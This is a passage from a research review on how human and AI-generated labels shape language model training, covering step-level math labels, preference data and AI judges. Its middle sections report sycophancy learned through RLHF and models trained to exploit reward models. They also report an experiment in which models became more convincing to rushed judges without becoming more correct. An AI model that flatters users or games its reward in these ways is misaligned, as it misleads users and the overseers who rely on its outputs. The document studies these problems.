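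This rule works less well when a model repairs its own mistake. Suppose the model adds a fifth step in which it tries x = 3, gets −3 on one side and 5 on the other, then goes back and finds x = 7. Step 2 is still wrong, but a rater who stops at that step never records the repair.

### DeepMind's grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters to find the first "major mistake" in each of a model's solutions to grade-school word problems. Raters could see a reference solution for each problem. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The first major mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect.

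To qualify, candidates had to judge at least three of four solutions correctly. Three of the researchers had agreed on the mistake in each solution. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed. The researchers later removed the work of four raters, about a fifth of the training data, because those four agreed with others less than 75% of the time. That left 9,856 step-level labels on 1,560 solutions.

The remaining raters named the same first error 92% of the time. In a separate task, raters judged whether solutions with the right final answer contained any faulty step. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, partly because most of these solutions had no errors. The researchers also found mistakes harder to spot when the final answer was right. One rater failed a solution because it contained a blank line, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

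Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on final-answer labels and another on step-level labels, then used each to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with final-answer labels and 14.1% with step-level labels. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 4.4% had a faulty step with final-answer labels and 3.5% with step-level labels. This difference is small given how often raters disagreed about such steps.

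The model trained on final-answer labels seems to have learned to check the steps too. Its judgments matched the step-level labels 85% of the time, but matched final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

### PRM800K

OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems and collected about 80 times as many labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step-level labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. "PRM" stands for process reward model, the usual term for a reward model trained on step-level labels.

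Raters first labeled 30 gold items and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75%. OpenAI then mixed 10 to 20 gold problems into each of ten rounds of collection and removed raters whose work got much worse. Raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because OpenAI didn't want to steer them towards one method.

Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, but Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion. In an appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, while a positive one also makes progress. Step 1 of the algebra solution would be neutral under the second definition and probably positive under the first. Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative had little effect on the results. The reward model picked a correct solution for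 78.2% of test problems when they counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative.

At first, raters compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of sensible steps that led nowhere. OpenAI therefore switched to having raters label complete solutions, stopping at the first step they marked negative. This method produced about 95% of the labels. Stopping there also limits the work, because a rater without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong.

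OpenAI mostly gave raters "convincing wrong answers", solutions that its current reward model scored highly although the final answer was wrong. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so labeling the steps should help correct it. In a simulation, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. The simulation used labels from a large reward model because repeating the whole collection with human raters would have cost too much.

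On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on step-level labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the model's most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. Step-level labels also gave better results when OpenAI used the same solutions for both, but in that comparison the labels came from the large reward model instead of people.

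DeepMind's final-answer error rates were almost equal with step-level labels (12.9%) and final-answer labels (12.7%). Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to scale. In their experiments, a small number of step-level labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels, and step-level labels did better once there were more of them. Their problems were also harder, and they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, while DeepMind also used one to train the model that wrote them.

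### Replacing the rater with sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without raters. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. Developers can use this score directly or turn it into a yes-or-no label, for example by calling a step correct if any of eight continuations reaches the answer.

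*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error without testing every step. It starts in the middle of the solution. If a continuation from there succeeds, the first error must be in the second half, and the search continues there. With 16 steps and eight continuations for each step tested, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128.

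The method measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the latest step is correct. After the false step 3x − 4 = x + 2, a model that checks its work may still reach x = 7. If it does so 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the false step will be labeled correct. If a problem is so hard that the model finishes it only 10% of the time after a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the correct step will be labeled wrong.

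*Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that the first kind of error is more common with models that review their own reasoning. Labeling nearly a million steps for that study took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 83 seconds per step. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, that is about five cents per label.

### ProcessBench: experts look for the first error

To test whether models can find mistakes, researchers need solutions with reliable human labels. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to mark the first error in solutions by 12 open models. Because the models divided their work into steps very differently, the researchers first had another language model redivide the solutions. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions.

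Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed. If no three of the five gave the same result, the researchers dropped the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall, so the agreement figures below describe only the cases that experts could settle:

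| Source of problems | Right final answer but a faulty step | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agreed less often on faulty solutions partly because agreement required choosing the same step, whereas "no error" is a single option. The first column is the best argument for step-level labels, because on the hardest problems more than half of the solutions that passed a final-answer check contained a mistake. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training only on final answers has a basic limitation. The rates come from 2024 models, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes on the same problems.

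### Human labels against automatic ones

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the same team at Qwen, Alibaba's language model group, compared three sources of step-level labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each source, then tested each model on picking the best of eight solutions and on finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, so a model can't score well by calling everything correct.

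| Source of labels | Training examples | Best of eight has the right answer | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human-labeled set had less than a third as many examples, and it ranked last in the first test but first in the second. The best-of-eight test checks only final answers, so a model can score well by accepting flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The differences in that test are also small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three.

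The first two rows, sampling and the model judge, use the same solutions, while PRM800K contains different ones, written by an OpenAI model. Comparing sampling with the judge therefore better isolates the effect of who labeled the steps than comparing either with PRM800K. The judge did better than sampling at finding errors.

Automatic labels improved when Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods and kept only solutions where both found the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on a larger filtered dataset scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the one trained on PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that the researchers asked to check each step, reached 87.9. By early 2025, human labels were no longer the best available way to build an error finder for this kind of mathematics, although the comparison itself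 relied on labels supplied by people.

### Marking a line, correcting it and trying again

Some paid contributors correct errors as well as marking them. In circe's account of a friend's work on Outlier, the contributor proposes a mathematics problem with one definite answer, and the model tries to reach it through a correct argument. If the argument fails, the contributor marks the first faulty line and writes a correct one, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the whole argument is right, typically for up to three or four corrections.

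In the algebra example, the contributor would mark step 2 and write 3x − 12 = x + 2, and the model would finish the solution from there. The record would show where the error is, how a human corrected it and what the model wrote next, which is more than PRM800K's labels provide for most solutions.

Uesato and colleagues had also asked raters to correct faulty steps, but gave up. Raters often stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model was using a different, valid method, and the researchers couldn't easily measure whether two corrections agreed. On Outlier, a retry that reaches the known answer is some evidence that the correction was sound, though a model can also recover from a bad correction.

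Outlier doesn't pay for problems that the model solves too quickly, so the data concentrate on problems it fails. OpenAI's choice of convincing wrong answers had a similar effect, but OpenAI paid for the search for difficult cases, while Outlier's contributors risk spending an unpaid hour on it. Contributors also have a reason to write obscure or ambiguous problems, because they need the model to fail. Other mathematicians have to approve each problem and its answer, which limits this.

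### Where step-level labels remain useful

Many reasoning models now learn from final answers that a program can check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes step-level rewards as a supplement to these checks. One method it covers, PRIME, derives step-level rewards from outcome labels during training, so no one labels individual steps. Another objection to step-level reward models is that an assistant can learn to exploit them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point in favor of its own method, which uses programmed checks instead.

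Step-level labels still help when the goal is to locate a mistake. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen's reward model, trained on a large set of step-level labels, beat the paper's own method overall on ProcessBench. Those labels came from sampling and a model judge, so the result supports labeling steps but doesn't show that people have to do the labeling.

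Proofs are an obvious place for human labels because they have no final number to check, though software can label some of their steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) takes labels from Z3 and Isabelle, programs that check formal logic. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a similar program, to label steps in proofs written in ordinary language. These programs can check only a formal version of each step, so a bad translation can produce a wrong label. A plan for a biology experiment usually has neither a formal version nor a single right answer, so an expert or a model that imitates one has to judge it.

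Agents' action logs pose a different difficulty, because a search that finds nothing may still have been a sensible step. Developers often have to estimate a step's value from how the task ended, though tools for human labeling exist. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a manual page for the annotation software Potato, describes a default mode in which the rater clicks the first incorrect action and the software marks all earlier ones correct. This is fast, but it works better for proofs than for agents, which may open the wrong file, notice the mistake and go back.

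In recent agent research, people also check a sample of automatic labels. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, researchers labeled 50 runs and agreed with the language model's labels on 84% of steps. In a separate audit, a stronger model's agreement with the labels was high on answers (a kappa of 0.82), lower on searches (0.52) and very low on reasoning steps (0.12), which were judged on whether the thought added anything useful. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of software testing, researchers reviewed 450 automatic labels and changed 46. Because they were correcting existing labels rather than labeling from scratch, they may have let some doubtful ones stand.

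## Training experiments that trace model behavior to the data

Most studies of preference labels do not train an assistant on them. To find out whether raters caused an assistant's habit, such as flattery, researchers can look for that tendency in the labels, test what a reward model learned from the labels, or train assistants on datasets that differ in one respect. Only the last method directly shows the effect on an assistant, and few researchers have used it.

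An assistant's behavior may have causes other than the preference labels. The pretrained model may already behave that way, or the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the assistant during training) may exaggerate a preference that raters showed only weakly.

### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

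Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer labelers preferred, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage, so the labels mildly rewarded agreement with the user but also rewarded accuracy.

A good answer agrees with a user who is right, for example one who says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore took into account whether each claim deserved agreement. A language model graded the claims and how much each answer agreed with them. In a check of 299 answers, the model matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

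| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the claim that raters teach models to flatter, because the preference for agreement is small and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Anthropic's data fit this argument. For valid factual claims, raters preferred the answer that agreed more over the one that agreed less by a margin of 14.5 percentage points. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was only 3.4 points.

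Arena's votes don't fit this pattern. Its voters preferred more agreement by 14.2 points for valid factual claims and by 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, the largest margin for Arena in the study's main comparison. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred less agreement in those invalid cases. The three projects had different raters, prompts and instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these caused the different results.

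### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

Sharma and colleagues chose their features in advance, so they could only find preferences they had thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features in the data:

1. Convert both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
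2. Train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference with an average of four out of 32 features.
3. Have a language model examine examples of each feature and describe it in words.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The features recovered about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict beyond guessing. Some of the results were:

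| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
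| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Arena data but less likely in Anthropic's. A developer that mixes these datasets may therefore train on contradictory preferences without noticing.

The negative correlation between sustainability and rater preference in Community Alignment is misleading. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including when a user asks about it.

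### From a slight preference to a strong habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how training can magnify a small preference. In its analysis, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model.

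Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which gives it a lead of about 0.36 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the assistant can only give one of two answers, its behavior after training depends on where it started and how strong the penalty is:

| How often the starting model agrees | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 97% |
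| 10% | 14% | 80% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 27% |

The lead comes from the data, the first column comes from the starting model, and the developer sets β. With a weak penalty, an assistant that started out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing almost every time, even though 41% of the raters' choices went the other way.

Raters' preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a more agreeable assistant, because answers also differ in other ways. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the analysis as showing that the direction of change depends on whether the starting model's agreeable answers tend to receive higher rewards. If those answers are also vague, for example, raters' dislike of vagueness could outweigh their preference for agreement.

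When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. When they used this version to pick the best of several answers, the results were more truthful than with the original. The original model could evidently recognize some truthful answers that it didn't normally score highest.

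Sycophancy can also arise after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no change to the training data. The slight preference for sycophancy in the labels explains part of the incentive, but the optimizer and the way a company deploys the assistant can matter more.

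### What reward models learn about length, confidence and refusals

Answer length was an early example of a reward model favoring the wrong trait. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with a reward model based on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and that the assistant wrote longer answers of lower quality. The preference for length came from the votes, but optimization made the answers longer than was useful.

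A confident tone can also hide errors. Wen and colleagues, citing Hosking and colleagues (2023), describe how people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. Movva and colleagues found that Anthropic's raters marked down expressions of uncertainty, and they cite earlier evidence that training on this data makes models overconfident. The raters may have objected to doubt only when an answer was available, but a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalize doubt in every case.

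This preference for confidence is not universal, since PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to responses with definite opinions. PRISM had encouraged them to discuss controversial subjects, where certainty is harder to justify. The choice of prompts is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the preference as a general human tendency to favor confidence.

The evidence on refusals is stronger because Movva and colleagues changed the labels and retrained the reward model. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Arena's votes. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, it picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

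They then found the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them to favor the refusal. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. Since the starting model and the training method stayed the same, the votes must have caused much of the problem. The experiment tested only the reward model, not how much safer an assistant trained with it would become.

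### Testing a reward model on new raters

A reward model could also learn preferences peculiar to a small team of raters. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's raters into five groups, trained reward models on the ratings from four groups and tested them on the fifth group's. Accuracy was less than three percentage points lower for the group left out of training, so most of what the models had learned carried over to other people.

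Raters who only evaluated the finished assistants liked InstructGPT about as much as the raters who produced its training data did, so the quirks of individual raters are a poor explanation for its success.

Both groups came from the same vendors, though, so they may share preferences that other users don't. If both groups liked long answers, a reward model could score longer answers higher and still pass the test. Holding out raters by country, profession or vendor would be a harder test than holding out individuals from one pool.

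### When raters choose the more harmful reply

In its 2022 campaign, Anthropic had red-teaming raters pick the more harmful reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues at the company came to believe that this method had made it harder for one assistant to be both helpful and harmless.

When raters choose the worse reply, a developer can easily reverse the labels afterwards by treating the other reply as the better one. But reversing the labels can't recover the conversations that would have followed from better replies. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's house. A good assistant might decline and suggest calling the police if the neighbor could be hurt. If raters keep choosing the reply that explains how to pick the lock, later pairs contain few refusals that also offer help. A reward model trained on those pairs may learn that any refusal is good enough.

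Bai and colleagues presented this explanation as a belief. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict by nature, since a refusal doesn't help the person who made the request. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would need to train the same starting model on the same amount of data from a second group of raters who chose the less harmful reply.

### Changing the raters, the scale and the algorithm

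In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different versions of one set of ratings. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They scored each answer on five-point scales for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the answers came from a model without safety filters.

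The researchers then trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO except in one comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The effects below are averages across the seven models, and a difference of 0.05 corresponds to five percentage points:

| What changed | First version compared with the second | Effect |
|---|---|---|
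| Gender | Women's ratings, men's ratings | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Politics | Liberals' ratings, conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| Ethnicity | White raters, Black raters | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Scale | Five points, two points | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Disagreement | All ratings, majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| Algorithm | DPO, GRPO | Toxicity 0.139 lower |

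In each of the first three comparisons, the groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, and the effects were consistent across the seven models. This is good evidence that the choice of raters affected the models' behavior, although the effects were small. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so these results don't describe what every woman or every conservative prefers.

The scores don't show whose ratings produced the better assistant. Black participants had rated the original answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants had. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more like the White participants did, it would give lower scores to a model trained on Black participants' ratings even if Black users preferred that model. To find out which model each group prefers, the researchers would have to ask members of both groups to judge the finished models.

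Ali and colleagues conclude from the fifth comparison that disagreement between raters contains useful information, but their other results complicate this conclusion. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though averaging, like a majority vote, leaves only one label per answer.

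The average may have worked better because it keeps more information about degree. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 3, 3 and 5, a majority vote gives 3 and the rounded average gives 4. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039, possibly for lack of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left only about 260 of 1,761. The two-point scale also lost some data because the researchers dropped neutral ratings. Rating formats can also change the labels people give, but this experiment didn't test that because every version came from the same original ratings.

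The largest difference in the table comes from the optimizer. With the same amount of data, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) by 0.020. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The result shows that the same opinions can have a large or a negligible effect on a model, depending on the algorithm, but it doesn't prove that DPO is generally better, because the two methods need data in different formats and have different settings.

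### More convincing without being more correct

The hurried judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment evaluated the models, but none of their judgments went into training. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the common worry that hurried raters teach an assistant to sound right instead of being right, though people often cite it as evidence.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on ratings made without a time limit or on Arena votes. In the second task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed two simple tests.

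Thirty-five people hired through Upwork then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF:

| Training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed ratings of answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
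| Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs directly, accuracy did rise, and the resulting models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a simpler explanation for the first task. The reward models never received the text the questions were about, and the assistant received an excerpt so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. Training could therefore reward a plausible argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer.

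Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes with the full text, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the assistant exploiting the reward model. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the starting model or the other changes may also have mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model.

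The missing information explains the result on the questions about texts better than human weakness does. It affects the programming result less, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. But the reward for the programming task came from automatic tests, which Wen and colleagues had modeled on the simple checks that people wrote in a pilot study. Training produced programs that passed these weak tests and also fooled people who relied on similar checks.

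Neither study shows how training on rushed labels affects an assistant. Testing this would require collecting two sets of labels for the same answers, one under a short time limit and one without, and training an assistant on each set.

### Does raters' dialect explain chatbots' favorite words?

After ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that chatbots overused words such as "delve". One popular explanation is that developers hired raters in Africa, where these words may be more common in local English. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

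One study began by comparing two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, one only pretrained and the other also post-trained. Each version continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The post-trained version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the pretrained version, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with less than once. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in the post-trained version's text.

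Pretraining alone is therefore a poor explanation. But Meta's post-training included demonstrations and safety training as well as preference data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of raters' choices.

Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that had become more common. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

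They describe this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. Its reported figures imply a range of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than the main test suggests.

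The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. The word had the largest percentage increase of any, but participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out as typical AI writing. They had already removed abstracts with the best-known AI words, so the experiment can't show whether people like "delve".

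The study also can't test the dialect explanation, because it had no comparison group from countries such as the United States or Britain. Juzek and Ward note that earlier follow-up work hadn't substantiated the claim, and they suggest other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. People who skim an unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. To test the role of dialect, researchers would have Nigerians and Americans of similar ages judge the same pairs, then train a model on each group's choices and count how often it uses the overused words.

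## Human labels compared with AI labels, and what people are still paid to judge

In AI feedback, a language model judges responses in place of a human rater, and its choices go into the same kind of training set. A developer that finds odd behavior in its assistant may therefore have to look for the cause in the judging model's preferences.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

The Chinese dataset built for *TaP* shows a typical procedure:

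1. The judge, GPT-4, receives a prompt, two answers and four criteria: relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.
2. It scores both answers on each criterion.
3. The software swaps the answers and asks again, because models tend to favor the answer in a particular position.
4. The software averages all the scores, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

Suppose answer A is better by half a point, but the judge adds a point to whichever answer comes first. A leads by 1.5 points when it comes first and trails by 0.5 when it comes second, so its average lead is the correct 0.5. Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because that preference is the same in both orders.

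The question format matters for AI judges too. TaP's researchers showed the judge both answers together because, when it scored them separately, it often gave similar answers the same score. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that using AI scores to determine the winner matched earlier human labels better than asking the AI to choose directly.

### Cost, speed and consistency

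AI labels are far cheaper and faster than human labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three low-priced language models make 5,003 judgments of whether, or how well, a text met a written criterion. The models cost about $2, $4 and $20, and took between 14 and 105 minutes. Paying people for the same number of judgments would have cost about $500 at ten cents each, or $25,000 at the hypothetical $5 for comparing two answers.

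AI judges also agree with one another more than people do. On 300 pairs from TaP, three doctoral students agreed with each other 77 to 80% of the time, while six AI judges agreed with each other 90 to 96% of the time. A student and an AI judge agreed 83% of the time on average, slightly more than two students did.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a larger gap. An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts' scores, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. This comparison favors the judge, because averaging 16 experts' scores cancels out much of their individual noise. A fairer benchmark is one expert's correlation with the average of the other 15, which these figures imply is about 0.34. The judge's correlation was still about twice as high, so a good AI judge can predict a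 group's average view better than a typical member of the group can.

### Why agreement among AI judges is weak evidence

Two judges that make the same mistake agree just as surely as two that are right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens by comparing AI judges' choices with a benchmark's reference labels. They then estimated how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

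n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Five small open models each judged the pairs under two sets of instructions, so they counted as ten judges. Their ρ was 0.21, so together they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger AI judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the panel of three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

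Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because when a reference label is wrong, three judges that correctly reject it are all marked wrong. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, judges that scored 92% accuracy on the benchmark but were otherwise independent would show a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed their estimate for the ten judges based on small models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels mattered much less than they would for more accurate judges.

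Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in judgments of single answers. On answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, four AI judges had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human labels. A program that always gave the same score would have matched the human label 60% of the time, more often than any of the four AI judges did. Part of the gap may come from different ways of using the scale, because the AI judges worked from criteria that the researchers had rewritten, while the human raters had NVIDIA's own guidelines.

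AI judges disagree on some questions of taste, so a developer's choice of judge affects the labels it gets. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models on different AI systems' ratings of research ideas. A reward model trained on ratings from Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicted Haiku's preferences 9 percentage points better than one trained on ratings from Terra, an OpenAI model.

### People, AI and both together

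The AI company Skywork compared several ways of labeling the same pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, divided the pairs into objective ones and subjective ones, whose labels people might dispute, and measured how often each method matched labels that people had given earlier:

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
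| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The people who produced the reference labels could use search engines and chatbots, which put people without those tools at a disadvantage. In the last row, the AI judges saw up to eight similar pairs with their human labels, taken from the same pool as the reference labels, so some of the improvement could come from near-copies of the test pairs.

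The more useful test is whether the labels improve a reward model. Skywork's starting model scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. In small experiments, Liu and colleagues added data that people or AI systems had checked in different ways:

| Who checked the new data | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and both answers | 0.4 |
| People who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
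| People with those notes, search engines and chatbots | 3.2 |

Unaided people did only slightly better than AI alone, and most of the improvement came from giving people better information. Liu and colleagues still call the last method human annotation because a person makes the final decision. Other projects might call the same labels AI feedback.

The advantage of human guidance persisted over eight rounds of collection. The reward model reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 with AI filtering alone. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the strongest models of 2025 at scale, and they concede that the AI judges' limited ability may have contributed to the gap. When they combined all the project's judges, including several stronger ones added late, the judges together scored 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data.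 The weak result for AI filtering alone may therefore not hold for current judges.

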